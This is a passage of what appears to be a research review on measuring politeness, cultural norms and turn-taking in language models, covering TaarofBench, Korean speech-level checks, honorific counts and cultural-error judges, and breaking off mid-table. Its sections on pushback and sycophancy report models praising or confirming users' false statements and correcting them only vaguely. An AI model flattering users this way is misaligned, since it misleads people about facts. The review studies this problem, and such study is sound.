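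Recognition and writing are still related, with a correlation in the published scores of about 0.77 for titles and 0.40 for slogans (1 would mean a perfect match). A choice test therefore gives some idea of which models write well, but it was a weak guide for the longer texts.

The writing scores also have problems. Models often put the words "Hong Kong" into a slogan instead of imitating the city's humour, and the classifier may reward this. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the words of real Hong Kong texts, a similar classifier still recognised them, which suggests it relies on typical vocabulary. Titles and slogans are also very different from conversation.

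Yes-or-no questions can also make a model look more knowledgeable than it is if most of the examples show correct behaviour. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026) tested seven small models on descriptions of Iranian customs, once with a person following the custom and once with a person breaking it. Six of the seven were better at accepting correct behaviour than at rejecting violations. Qwen2-7B accepted 84% of the correct descriptions but rejected only 19% of the violations. Some models approved of both standing up when elders arrive and staying seated for comfort.

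### The taxi driver's offer

*We Politely Insist* (Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) presents TaarofBench, which covers the Persian ritual courtesy of taarof and has models write replies in situations where the literal meaning is misleading. At the end of a taxi ride in Iran, for example, the driver may tell the passenger, "Be my guest this time." A foreigner might thank the driver and get out, but an Iranian would normally recognise the formula and insist on paying.

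Sadr and colleagues collected 30 types of taarof from 15 academic and cultural references and wrote 100 scenes. Each scene has a place, two roles, some background, an opening line and one expected behaviour. GPT-4 then wrote two variations of every scene. This should give 300 scenes, but the total is 450, and the main text doesn't explain the difference. Five native speakers reviewed the full set.

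About 70% of the scenes call for taarof, and in the other 30% it would be out of place. In one that calls for it, a boss who is getting coffee offers some to an employee, who should decline at first. In one that doesn't, an employee brings a traditional tea to a meeting and offers it to the chief executive, who should accept because refusing could seem disrespectful. Both scenes involve the offer of a drink, so a model has to take the relationship into account.

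The 70/30 split makes overall accuracy a poor summary. A model that performed taarof correctly wherever it was due, but also everywhere else, would score 70% without distinguishing between the two kinds of scene. The five tested models scored only 52% to 56%. The scores for the two kinds of scene are therefore better read separately.

GPT-4 also served as the model judge. It was given the scene, the reply and the expected behaviour, and had to judge whether the reply matched that behaviour. This is easier than judging taarof unaided, because it doesn't require knowledge of the custom. Its verdicts agreed with human labels on 47 of 50 replies, or 94%. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 98%. A single figure also doesn't show whether the judge is as accurate on Persian replies as on English ones.

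| Who replied | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five models, prompted in English | 34–42% | 76–93% |

Each human group had 11 members, who replied to 30 of the scenes. Heritage speakers typically learned Persian from their families while growing up in another country. The models did about as well as the non-Iranians. The models' high scores in scenes where taarof is out of place are weak evidence that they know about Iran, since ordinary friendly directness is usually enough in those scenes.

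The five models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 with extra training on Persian text. Llama 3 scored highest where taarof was expected (41.7%), followed by Dorna (40.7%), so extra Persian text didn't help by itself. All five did best on gifts, perhaps because refusing a gift at first is also part of Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette. Requests and compliments were the hardest topics.

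A reply can also meet the expectation for a bad reason. In one restaurant scene, a woman offers to pay for dinner and the model should insist on paying. GPT-4o did insist, but explained that in "our culture" the man customarily pays. Sadr and colleagues had not given the model's character a gender, and the custom of insisting applies to men and women alike. A yes-or-no score for the expected behaviour doesn't record that a user might find this explanation insulting. In 110 matched pairs of scenes, GPT-4o met the expectation 43.6% of the time when the user was a woman and 30.9% when the user was a man.

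### Polite wording and the wrong response

Sadr and colleagues also ran Llama 3's replies through Polite Guard, an open-source classifier from Intel that sorts text into four levels of politeness. It labelled 84.5% of the replies "polite" or "somewhat polite". Only 41.7% of the same replies met Persian expectations. These are some of the replies that the classifier called polite:

| Situation | What the model did | What the scene called for |
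|---|---|---|
| A coworker offers some lunch | Accepted gladly and asked what it was | Refuse at first |
| A classmate praises the model's handwriting | Gave thanks and mentioned practising | Play down the compliment |
| A shopper remarks that the good things are on high shelves | Asked the shopper to reach a jar of saffron | Hesitate before asking |
| A friend offers to watch the model's child | Accepted at once | Decline at first |

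At least 42.8% of all replies (84.5 − 41.7) were therefore rated polite but failed by Persian standards, which is more than half of the replies that the classifier rated polite.

The classifier may have read the wording correctly, since "I'd love to try some" is a warm and polite sentence in English. But the speaker is accepting an offer, and polite wording doesn't settle whether accepting is appropriate. The same grateful acceptance is wrong for the employee offered coffee and right for the chief executive offered tea, so even a classifier with a perfect sense of Persian tone would need to know the scene. Researchers therefore cannot rely on a general politeness score to judge whether replies suit a culture, at least where manners depend on actions as well as words.

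TaarofBench is only partly a test of linguistic style, because accepting lunch and refusing it are different speech acts, even though a guest who refuses at first may still intend to eat. A stricter test of style would hold the speech act constant and examine the wording. *Do Large Language Models Understand Double Mismatches?* (2026) comes closer by testing Persian honorifics. Persian speakers can show respect for one person by using a plural pronoun, and can also convey intimacy by departing from the usual plural pattern elsewhere in the sentence. GPT-4 produced the respectful plural but not the version that combines respect with intimacy.

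### One expected behaviour for everyone

Native speakers departed from the expected behaviour in 18% of the scenes that called for taarof, and the benchmark counts all of these replies as errors. Some may be lapses, but others may come from people who use less taarof because of their age, their family or how close they feel to the other person. The answer key allows only one behaviour per scene, whereas Havaldar and colleagues use an accepted range.

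In one scene, a boss proposes a sushi dinner to an employee who is allergic to seafood. Under the answer key, the employee should not mention dietary needs at first, so the judge failed a reply that cheerfully promised to pick a restaurant without seafood. Plenty of Iranians would presumably mention an allergy. A model that follows the key has learned a rule from the literature on taarof, and those Iranians may find it less pleasant to talk to.

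The average of 81.8% doesn't show in which scenes the native speakers departed from the key. If most of them rejected it in the same few scenes, those scenes need a new key. If the departures were spread evenly across scenes, people differ, and a score should give partial credit. The 11 native speakers have already written replies to 30 scenes, so a researcher could count how many chose each behaviour and treat a scene that split them six to five differently from one on which all 11 agreed.

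The test also stops after one reply, but taarof often takes several. Sakhaeirad and colleagues describe a guest who refuses food twice and accepts the third offer. TaarofBench tests the later stages only by describing the earlier ones. In one scene, a guest has already declined chocolate a couple of times, the host insists, and the guest is expected to accept. Such scenes don't show whether a model that refuses a first offer would accept a later one in the same conversation.

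*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) objects that TaarofBench is too narrow for assessing cultural alignment, since it covers one kind of interaction in one culture. The objection is fair if someone uses the score to judge how well a model suits Iranians in general. The narrow focus is useful for studying politeness, because it allows the scenes to differ in who offers what to whom.

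### Persian prompts and the words "in Iran"

When Sadr and colleagues translated the scenes into Persian, every model did better on those where taarof was expected. DeepSeek V3's score rose from 36.6% to 68.6%. GPT-4o gained 33.1 percentage points, Claude 3.5 Haiku gained 25.2, Llama 3 gained 12.8 and Dorna gained 11.0.

By contrast, naming the country had little effect on the larger models. Removing "in Iran" from the English scenes barely changed the scores of GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek, although it lowered Llama 3's by 11.7 points and Dorna's by 4.5. The larger models could evidently produce much more taarof than they did in English, but naming the country wasn't enough to make them do so. *Evaluating Cultural and Linguistic Alignment Across the LLMs* reports that GPT-4 similarly shifted its style when prompted in Chinese. The benchmark from Havaldar and colleagues names a country but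 keeps every conversation in English, so its scores may understate what the same models would do in Japanese or Korean.

However, language is a crude signal of what a user wants. A chatbot that relied on it would reply to an Iranian writing in English as if to a foreigner, and would give ritual refusals to a foreigner learning Persian, who might take them literally. Persian also has many speakers in Afghanistan and Tajikistan, and a benchmark based on Iran doesn't test their customs.

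### Teaching a model taarof

Sadr and colleagues tried three ways to improve Llama 3 and tested them on 105 scenes kept out of the training data. The first was to put 12 example replies into the prompt. The second was supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further to imitate good replies. The third was direct preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of replies so that it favours the better one.

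| Method | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 37.2% | 63.0% |
| 12 examples in the prompt | 57.6% | not given |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.0% | 77.8% |
| Direct preference optimization | 79.5% | 70.4% |

With preference training, the model came close to the native speakers' 81.8%. Its score also rose slightly, from 63.0% to 70.4%, in scenes where taarof was out of place, so it had not simply learned to refuse everything. But judging by the percentages, there were only 27 such scenes, and the model went from 17 correct replies to 19.

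The gains may partly reflect GPT-4's preferences, because GPT-4 wrote some of the training examples, which the researchers filtered by hand, and then judged the results. It approved one reply from a scene at a cinema, where a friend offers to buy popcorn. The trained model insisted on paying, as it should, but added, "You're a guest in our home," which an Iranian would be unlikely to say at a popcorn stand.

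### What newer models might do

All five models date from 2024, and several generations of stronger models have followed. As of December 2026, no known study has run TaarofBench on the newer models, so the scores of 34% to 42% shouldn't be taken as an estimate for current ones. The problem with the politeness classifier doesn't depend on the model's age, because a warm acceptance in the wrong place would look just as polite coming from a newer model.

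The closest later evidence is from *TARAZ* (Iranmanesh, Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether 15 models knew Iranian social norms, using 535 short-answer questions in Persian. As graded by a model, GPT-5 got 41.7% right and Claude Opus 4.1 got 42.1%, slightly less than the older DeepSeek-V3 with 44.3%. But on questions about short stories set in Persian culture, GPT-5 scored 74.5% and DeepSeek-V3 48.6%. Each norm question has only one accepted answer, averaging under three words, so strict marking may partly explain the low scores. A model can also follow a custom in conversation without being able to name it.

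### Asking people about the tone

Another way to score written replies is to ask people from the culture what they think of them. Tenzer and colleagues did this with their five office e-mails from an American employee to a Japanese supervisor. The e-mails asked for a deadline extension, declined an after-hours event, disagreed with a timeline, apologised for wrong data and expressed thanks. GPT-4.5 translated each one with three different prompts. The first asked only for a translation, the second said that the recipient was a Japanese supervisor and asked for a suitably polite tone, and the third also explained Japanese business etiquette.

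A Japanese research assistant marked features of style in the e-mails, and 50 native speakers rated the translations from 1 to 7.

| | Translation only | Recipient named | Etiquette explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of address | First name | Surname | Surname, often with job title |
| Intensifiers (6 in the English originals) | 7 | 12 | 12 |
| Self-deprecating phrases (none in the originals) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
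| Rated appropriateness | 5.52 | 5.72 | 5.83 |
| Rated willingness to comply | 5.41 | 5.55 | 5.64 |

The intensifiers mostly strengthened apologies and thanks, which made the e-mails more deferential. For the deadline request, the detailed prompt produced a phrase meaning "my failure to check properly", which had no equivalent in the English. Under all three prompts, the model almost always omitted "I", as Japanese grammar allows, and used explicit self-reference only in the apology, where it signals full responsibility.

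Directness hardly changed, even though the detailed prompt described Japanese communication as often indirect. Only four to six passages in each set of e-mails received a directness code, so a moderate shift would have been hard to detect. Still, the clearest changes were in forms of address and expressions of humility, which fits the point that Japanese speakers can show deference without hinting.

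Raters found the translations from both prompts with cultural guidance significantly more appropriate than those from the plain prompt. The difference between the two guided prompts could be due to chance, so most of the benefit came from saying who would read the e-mail. Only the detailed prompt scored clearly higher than the plain one on willingness to comply. All these gains are modest, at most about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, and the plain translations already scored 5.52 even though they addressed a superior by first name. The raters saw no human translations, so it isn't clear how far 5.83 falls short of what a skilled Japanese writer would achieve.

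### Replies that people prefer and replies that people write

A model can get high ratings without writing the way people do. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) uses scenes, all written in English, in which someone asks for an opinion on a presentation, a song or other work. The person answering has a true opinion of zero to three hearts and wants to be informative, kind, or both.

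In the choice version, models picked from eight phrases such as "It was bad" and "It wasn't terrible". The larger models reproduced a known human habit of describing poor work with a negated adjective, as in the second phrase. The test measured a real preference, but when people and models wrote freely, 35 of 1,248 replies (about 3%) used such wording. Many of the free replies gave a plain verdict with an adjective, but few negated it.

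Judges preferred free-form replies from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 to people's replies in 66% of comparisons. But the models used more negative politeness, such as hedges and indirect wording, even when praising good work, a situation in which people tended to use less. A listener could mistake hedged praise for mild criticism. Zhao and Hawkins could not identify which strategies made a reply popular, and suggest that judges may simply have picked whichever reply sounded nicer. A preference vote and a comparison with human speech can therefore favour different models, and a developer has to decide which matters more.

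These judges all read English, and people who speak other languages may have different preferences. In *PragAlign*, Zhong and Hachisuka (2026) compared rankings of replies in Chinese and Japanese. The PragAlign system helps users draft messages. Before a model writes a reply, the system sorts the relevant facts into observed, inferred and unknown. If a missing fact, such as who else will read the reply, could change what the model writes, the system asks the user one question. Zhong and Hachisuka compared the system's replies with replies prompted by a direct request and by a general reminder to consider relationship, channel and tone.

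Nine Chinese speakers and three Japanese speakers ranked the three replies in ten matched scenes, each group in its own language. A lower average rank is better.

| Method | Chinese average rank | Japanese average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 2.31 | 1.87 |
| General reminder | 2.08 | 2.17 |
| PragAlign | 1.61 | 1.97 |

The Chinese raters clearly preferred PragAlign. The Japanese rankings showed no significant difference between the methods, which is unsurprising with three raters. The groups chose the same winner in five of the 10 scenes, and PragAlign won four of those. According to Zhong and Hachisuka, the groups tended to agree on how a reply should handle facts and commitments, and to differ on brevity, boundaries and how much to explain.

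Five matches out of ten are weak evidence of either shared or different tastes. If each group's winner were random, the groups would agree in 3.3 scenes on average, and in five or more about 21% of the time. Some of PragAlign's success may come from the extra fact a user supplies when answering its question, which could improve a reply without any change in manners. Each group read replies only in its own language, so a difference in taste between Chinese and Japanese raters could not be told apart from a difference in how well the model writes the two languages.

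## Counting features of style in model answers

Researchers can also study a model's manner without first deciding which reply is right. They define a feature, such as praise or an honorific verb, label it wherever it occurs in a large set of answers, and compare how often it occurs in different languages or for different countries. A language model usually does the labelling, and native speakers check a sample. The result is a rate, which shows what a model tends to do but not whether anyone likes it. (How the user's own tone affects answers is a separate question, on which Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, found that polite prompts raised average answer quality by up to 11%, with effects that varied by language and model.)

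### Correcting a false statement in five languages

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) applies the method to cases where a user states something false while asking for something else, a situation in which directness matters a good deal. A student might mention an astronomy exam, ask for search terms, and add that, according to the textbook, sunspots peak every hundred years. They actually peak about every eleven years, and a helpful answer should point this out even though the student didn't ask.

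The researchers created 537 such false statements in each of English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba by filling wrong answers into exam questions. The user was either a student or a professor, and the statement came from a textbook, a friend, the internet or another source. Seven models answered, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers also asked each model directly whether the statement was true, which shows roughly how many errors it can recognise.

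Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, then marked four types of phrase in the answers:

| Phrase type | Example in English | Example translated from Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit refutation | "is false" | "This statement is factually incorrect" |
| Indirect pushback | "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification" | "I would like to correct one small thing" |
| Praise | "excellent and insightful" | "very important" |
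| Confirmation | "validates your finding" | "will be able to confirm" |

Ten native speakers, two for each language, labelled 1,000 lines to check Gemini's labels. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa between the two speakers of each language ranged from 0.80 to 0.89. Kappa between Gemini and the speakers ranged from 0.67 in Yoruba to 0.78 in English.

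The human figures probably overstate agreement somewhat for the four languages other than English. Annotators in those languages started from labels that the lead annotator had put on an English translation, and two people who edit the same suggestions tend to agree. They did overrule some of the labels. For instance, both German annotators refused to count the German words for "vivid" and "practical" as praise. Gemini was also weakest on indirect pushback, the category on which the main cultural finding depends. Its kappa with individual annotators was only 0.55 to 0.69 for indirect pushback, compared with 0.79 to 0.89 for praise.

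Models pushed back in some form in 65.3% of their answers to students and professors. In Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba, most of the answers that pushed back did so only indirectly. Overall, 29.4% of answers combined pushback with praise or confirmation, usually with the agreeable part first. Gemini 2.5 Pro combined the two in 60.1% of its answers. Models challenged a statement from a textbook less often than one from a friend.

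The 65.3% leaves out indirect corrections, because the annotators could not reliably judge technical content and marked only phrases that an ordinary reader would recognise as agreement or disagreement. An answer that recommends searching for "eleven-year solar cycle" without mentioning the hundred years counts as having no pushback, though it is what Brown and Levinson call an off-record hint. If models hint like this more in some languages than in others, the count will understate how much they correct users in those languages.

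### Cultural norms or weaker ability

The researchers observe that the pattern fits the common description of Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba speakers as belonging to high-context cultures. On this reading, the models learned from their training text how speakers of each language tell someone they are wrong.

For five of the seven models, Hindi answers contained more praise than answers in any other language. This is hard to explain by saying that the models absorbed Indian manners. According to the sociolinguistic research that *Pushback in a Haystack* cites, compliments are common in American English and more restrained in South Asia, so a model that had absorbed Indian manners should presumably praise Indian users less than American ones.

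A model may also hedge because it is less capable in a language, rather than to be polite. In Yoruba, for example, it may be unsure of a fact or of how to phrase a correction. Research on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whatever the facts, gives this explanation some support. Shah and Singh (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, tested six models in 38 languages and found that sycophancy rose sharply in languages with little training data, about equally on harmless and safety-critical topics. They link the rise to how many fragments a model breaks each word into. But models also tend to break words into more fragments in languages with little training text, so it is hard to tell which of the two causes the rise.

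The evidence on Hindi is mixed. In *Extending Beacon to Hindi* (2026), four smaller models were 12 to 16 percentage points more sycophantic in Hindi than in English, on 50 prompts per model. The study attributes the increase to the cultural adaptation of the prompts, which would make the language itself a smaller factor. But an earlier study by Palnitkar and colleagues found that, on health questions, models corrected false claims more often in Hindi than in English.

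Ability cannot be the whole explanation, because Chinese has plenty of training data and its corrections were mostly indirect too. The models also sometimes have the relevant knowledge. When the researchers made answers begin with "Wait a minute", or its equivalent in the user's language, the models pushed back more often. In English, some models then challenged false statements as often as they did when asked directly whether the statements were true. But part of the increase came from challenging correct statements.

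Several further comparisons would help to separate the two explanations:

- Keep only the statements that a model rejects in both English and Hindi when asked directly. If its corrections are still softer in Hindi, ignorance of the fact is not the reason.
- Compare true and false statements. A polite speaker softens corrections, while an unsure one also hedges about things that are true. The dataset already contains 895 true statements.
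- Read the models' reasoning. Most of the models reason in English before replying in another language, so a researcher could check whether a model had spotted the error before it wrote a vague reply.
- Ask native speakers to answer the same students and professors. Without their replies, nobody knows how indirect a Hindi or Yoruba correction should be.

The last comparison matters most, because a model could answer every factual question correctly and still misrepresent Indian manners. The inputs would also need care, because an awkwardly worded statement may prompt a hedged answer in any culture. The Hindi speakers on the team found the published translations of the exam questions archaic and sometimes ungrammatical, and the researchers replaced them with new machine translations.

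### When readers miss the correction

The researchers also tested whether corrections work, using 100 speakers each of English, German and Chinese. To conceal the study's purpose, they asked participants to imagine being a student and pick the best search terms from five model answers. Participants rated the accuracy of the student's statement, which was always false, before and after reading each answer. Each participant saw one type of answer: explicit refutation, indirect pushback alone, affirmation followed by indirect pushback, or affirmation alone.

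Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably moved beliefs in the right direction. After reading answers with only indirect pushback, participants rated the false statements as inaccurate in 28.7% of cases in English and 28.6% in German. With explicit refutation, the figures were 46.7% and 43.8%, so participants still missed the error in more than half of cases. Answers to such questions averaged 47 lines, of which only two or three contained pushback. Every answer in the reader study had its pushback in the first fifth, so placing the correction early did not solve the problem.

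Chinese speakers differed from the others in that the only answers that significantly corrected their beliefs were those that affirmed the statement first and then pushed back indirectly. Indirect pushback alone had no significant effect, which counts against the idea that Chinese readers are better at decoding a tactful correction. The result may have more to do with those particular answers than with Chinese readers, because there were only about 25 people per condition and five statements, which were different from those in the other languages. The researchers left out Hindi and Yoruba because the models did not consistently write natural-sounding text in them, which is some evidence for the ability explanation.

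A chatbot's gentle Hindi correction might get full marks on a benchmark that rewards local manners but fail a test of whether the student learned anything. A human teacher who corrects a student gently can watch the student's face and try again if the student hasn't understood. A chatbot that writes 47 lines usually gets no such signal, and the student may repeat the error in the exam.

The indirect category covers two different kinds of phrase, so the conflict is smaller than it looks. "I would like to correct one small thing" is modest, but it makes clear that a correction follows. "Highly controversial", a phrase the researchers found in Chinese answers, means that experts disagree, which is untrue of a plain factual error, so it changes the content as well as the style. A chatbot could reasonably make the first kind of phrase as soft as local manners require and avoid the second kind.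 In languages with honorifics, it can show respect through the verb form.

To check whether a model manages this, researchers would have to ask the same readers whether the tone was suitable and whether the statement was true. A style rating alone would not show that a student who enjoyed the answer still believes in the hundred-year cycle.

### Insider language and Grice's maxims

Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026), in *Not What, But How*, count a broader set of features with a system called FRANZ. They collected about 376,000 questions from Reddit forums devoted to India, China, the Philippines, the United States, Korea, Russia and Turkey. Three fairly small models, from the Llama, Gemma and Ministral families, answered each one, which gave about 1.1 million answers, nearly all in English. Model judges then labelled each answer for:

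- insider stance: whether the answer sounds as if it comes from a member of the community;
- human-like cues, such as empathy, emotion or a claimed personal history;
- generalisations about a group of people;
- the four maxims of the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers are truthful (quality), say as much as they need to and no more (quantity), stay relevant (relation), and speak clearly and in good order (manner).

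The clearest differences were between models. Ministral took an insider stance more often than the other two, by about 11 percentage points. It also generalised most in 19 of the 21 combinations of country and topic, such as education in India or food in Korea. Two users who ask the same question about Korea may therefore get answers in rather different default styles if they use different models.

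Comparisons between countries are much weaker, partly because people on each forum ask different questions. A bigger problem is the reliability of the judges' labels. Two people checked 150 labels for each feature. For the maxim of relation, one accepted the judge's label only 51% of the time and the other 73%. The judge had only two options, adherence or violation, so 51% is about the agreement expected from a coin toss. Agreement was higher for quantity and manner, at 71% for both with one annotator and 82% and 84% with the other. Labels for most human-like cues were right more than 90% of the time, but this is easier to achieve when a feature is rare, because "absent" is nearly always correct.

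Pawar and colleagues acknowledge a more basic problem that better judges would not fix, which is that the maxims reflect Western ideas of good conversation. "The air feels stuffy" is a good way to ask someone to open a window among people who expect hints, but a strict judge could mark it as irrelevant. Long courtesies before an answer may count as violations of quantity and manner, and a Persian speaker's ritual refusal is not literally sincere. A higher violation rate for one country may therefore mean only that its answers depart further from Western norms. For this reason, the researchers compare models only within a country and treat differences between countries as descriptive.

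They also found that answers with an insider stance were more likely to show empathy. This may be partly because the same words can lead to both labels. For example, "I understand how frustrating that is" expresses sympathy and contains a first-person pronoun, which can suggest an insider.

### Honorifics in Hindi and Bengali

Honorifics seem better suited to counting, because the grammar forces the writer to choose. "She is a doctor" is *ve chikitsak hain* in Hindi if the writer shows respect and *vaha chikitsak hai* if not. In *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings*, Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues (2025) counted such forms in 10,000 Hindi and 10,000 Bengali Wikipedia articles, and then in texts by six models.

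The Bengali articles used honorifics for 86.6% of their subjects and the Hindi articles for 77.9%. Based on the published ratios, the gap between men and women was larger in Hindi (about 82% of men and 68% of women) than in Bengali (88% and 85%). Malala Yousafzai, for instance, receives an honorific in Bengali but not in Hindi. In both languages, honorifics were less common for infamous people, children and foreigners.

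GPT-4o labelled the text. Its kappa with human annotators was 0.78 in Hindi but only 0.47 in Bengali, although the human annotators agreed closely with each other in both languages. It differed from them on 15% of its Bengali labels and 7% of its Hindi labels. The 8.7-point difference between the two Wikipedias is therefore not much larger than the labelling error, though errors in opposite directions may partly cancel out.

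When Mukherjee and colleagues compare the models' texts with Wikipedia, they mistakenly swap Wikipedia's two overall figures, giving Hindi 86.6% and Bengali 77.9%. The ratios for men and women confirm that the higher figure belongs to Bengali. GPT-4o used honorifics in 56.1% of its Hindi texts when it translated its own English paragraphs about named people, which is below both figures. But the claim that most models use more honorifics than Wikipedia in Bengali uses a baseline that is almost nine points too low.

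Even with the right baseline, matching Wikipedia would not clearly be a success, because a model that copied the Hindi articles perfectly would also show women less respect than men. Wikipedia's editing rules don't specify when to use honorifics, and in a small follow-up, native speakers disagreed about which forms they would choose for the same people. Counting can show that a model departs from a body of text, but people have to decide whether the model should imitate that text.

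### Korean verb endings in the car

When a company chooses the level of respect, a test can at least check whether the model keeps to it. *LoCar* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026), from a project between the university KAIST and the carmaker BMW, did this for a Korean in-car assistant. The researchers told models which of three speech levels to use and had model judges decide whether every sentence complied.

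The model judges often failed to tell the two polite levels apart. The researchers therefore added a rule that splits each answer into sentences, checks how each one ends, and fails the answer if any ending belongs to the wrong level. Only answers that pass go on to the model judge. Average agreement with human labels across the eight judges rose from 0.69 to 0.94, where 1 means every verdict matched.

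| Speech level | The verb "do" | Agreement, judge alone | Agreement with the ending check | Average success of 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal polite | *hamnida* | 0.56 | 0.97 | 66% |
| Informal polite | *haeyo* | 0.71 | 0.93 | 55% |
| Casual | *hae* | 0.81 | 0.91 | 87% |

Three of the judges scored 0.39 on the formal level before the change. Of the 54 answers that people had labelled for that level, 21 (39%) were correct, so the judges would have got the same score by approving every answer. Like the classifier that passed misplaced acceptances of Persian offers, they probably detected that an answer was polite but not that it was the wrong kind of polite. With the rule in place all three scored 1.00, so judging the formal level correctly depended almost entirely on the endings.

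The tested models had similar trouble. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept to the informal polite level 86% of the time, but Kanana did so only 7% of the time, even though a Korean company, Kakao, built it.

Jeong and colleagues point out that the rule works only because Korean marks the speech level at the end of the sentence, and that other languages would need a different check. The rule also tests whether the assistant follows its instructions, not whether it judges well how to speak to each driver. An assistant that addresses every driver in correct formal Korean passes, even if a driver who talks to it casually finds that stiff.

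### How well model judges find cultural errors

Most cultural mistakes have no fixed ending that a rule could detect. *JuICE* (2026) measures how well model judges find such mistakes in longer texts. It contains 1,050 stories, lists of ideas and pieces of advice written by models for the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, in English and in each country's main language. Two native speakers and two model judges marked errors in each text, and an error stayed in the dataset only if all the people who checked it agreed. The process involved 44 native speakers and produced 7,470 marked errors.

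The researchers call an error thin if it is superficial or easy to verify, such as a grammatical mistake or a wrong fact. An error is thick if recognising it takes a feel for the culture. One story set in Bangladesh had its character in a coffee shop, but local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. Another presented jasmine as a pleasant city smell in Indonesia, where people associate it with funerals and ceremonies. Errors of tone and register also count as thick, though much of the dataset concerns cultural content rather than style.

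Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the ten main judges, with an F1 score of 0.51. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged passages that match a real error, with recall, the share of real errors that the judge finds. Gemini's precision was 0.46 and its recall 0.55, so for every 100 errors in the dataset, it would find about 55 and also flag about 64 passages that match none of them. A flagged passage had to overlap only modestly with a real error to count as a match, so disagreement about where errors start and end explains little of the gap. GPT-5.5 scored 0.50 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.44. Newer models have since come out and may do better.

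These scores may be too harsh. The dataset keeps only errors on which the human checkers agreed, so some of the "false alarms" may be mistakes that a different reader would recognise. But the scores may be too generous to the newer Gemini and GPT models, because earlier versions helped to find the errors. No judge's recall was higher than 0.48 on the errors that people had found.

Recall depended strongly on the type of error. The six best judges found between 36% and 72% of explicit language errors, but only 19% to 31% of the places where a text left out essential cultural context. The researchers also tried fact-checking, adapting an earlier method that verifies individual claims, but it reached an F1 of only 0.20 with Wikipedia as the source and 0.12 with Google Search.

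This suggests keeping the judge's task narrow when counting features of style. Gemini 3.5 Flash agreed fairly well with people when it looked for phrases of four defined types, and the Korean judges did well once a rule handled the verb endings. Finding whatever a local reader would dislike is much harder. Better instructions help a little. Definitions and examples of each error type raised the recall of Gemma 4, an open model from Google, by 6.8 percentage points on thick errors and 4.5 on thin ones, though its precision fell. The choice of examples also matters. When the prompt showed only thin errors, Gemma found fewer errors in four of the five thick categories than it did with no examples.

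## Measuring turn-taking in spoken dialogue systems

A spoken answer can be correct and suitably worded but still come too early or too late. Testing its timing requires knowing how quickly people answer each other and how much that varies between cultures.

### How quickly people answer

*Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers, Enfield and colleagues, 2009) compared ten languages, from major world languages to those of small indigenous communities. It timed answers to yes-or-no questions in video recordings of natural conversation, from the end of the question to the start of the answer. The time is negative if the answer begins before the question ends.

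*Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* reports an average gap between turns of 208 milliseconds across all ten languages. Japanese speakers were the fastest, with an average of 7 milliseconds, and Danish speakers the slowest, with 469. Language Log's *Speaker-change offsets* quotes the medians, which are closer together, ranging from 0 milliseconds for English, Japanese, Tzeltal and Yélî-Dnye (spoken on an island of Papua New Guinea) to 300 for Danish, Lao and ǂĀkhoe Haiǁom (spoken in Namibia). Dutch, Italian and Korean fell within that range.

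These results support a shared rule because speakers of all ten languages tended to avoid talking at once and to keep silences short. In every language, the most common delay before an answer was between 0 and 200 milliseconds. People in every language also answered faster when they were confirming rather than denying, when they nodded or shook their heads, and when the questioner was looking at them.

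But the averages differ by almost half a second between Japanese and Danish. Stivers and colleagues suggest that people are so sensitive to tempo that small differences feel large, which would explain why anthropologists had reported fundamental contrasts in conversational style.

Yes-or-no questions are only one kind of exchange. *The intersection of turn-taking and repair* reports that answers in a Dutch corpus did not differ significantly in timing from a random sample of other turn changes, but that covers only one language. The ten languages also leave out likely exceptions such as Garrwa, an Aboriginal Australian language. *Expanded transition spaces* describes Garrwa conversations with longer silences between speakers than most research reports. However, a later study of 24 languages by Dingemanse and Liesenfeld found an average of only 59 milliseconds between turns, according to *Human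 turn-taking development*.

The length of gaps also depends on the kind of conversation. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, a review by Levinson and Torreira (2015), gives average gaps of 380 milliseconds in English, 363 in German and 389 in Japanese for a set of telephone calls about travel schedules. These are geometric means, which cannot include negative values, so they presumably exclude answers that began early. They therefore cannot be compared directly with the 7 milliseconds above, but they suggest that Japanese speakers are not quicker in every setting.

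Response delays can vary as much within one country as between languages. *"Dyadosyncrasy", Idiosyncrasy and Demographic Factors in Turn-Taking* (Cavalcanti and Skantze, 2025) analysed 10,950 telephone calls between strangers in the United States. The average delay was 300 milliseconds, and speakers' averages in individual calls had a standard deviation of 228 milliseconds, not much less than the gap between the Danish average and the average for all ten languages. The pairing of speakers explained about 42% of the variation, the individual speaker another 13%, and age, sex and topic less than 1% each. The study did not measure culture, but it suggests that a national average is a poor guide to the tempo that suits a particular user.

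### Pauses, gaps and overlaps

Researchers distinguish four measures:

- A pause is silence between two stretches of speech by the same person.
- A gap is silence between the end of one person's turn and the start of another's.
- An overlap is a period in which both people talk.
- Response latency is the time from the end of one turn to the start of the reply. It equals the gap if there is one, and many studies give it a negative value if the reply starts early.

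In this invented example, someone books a table through a voice assistant:

| Time in seconds | Speaker | Words |
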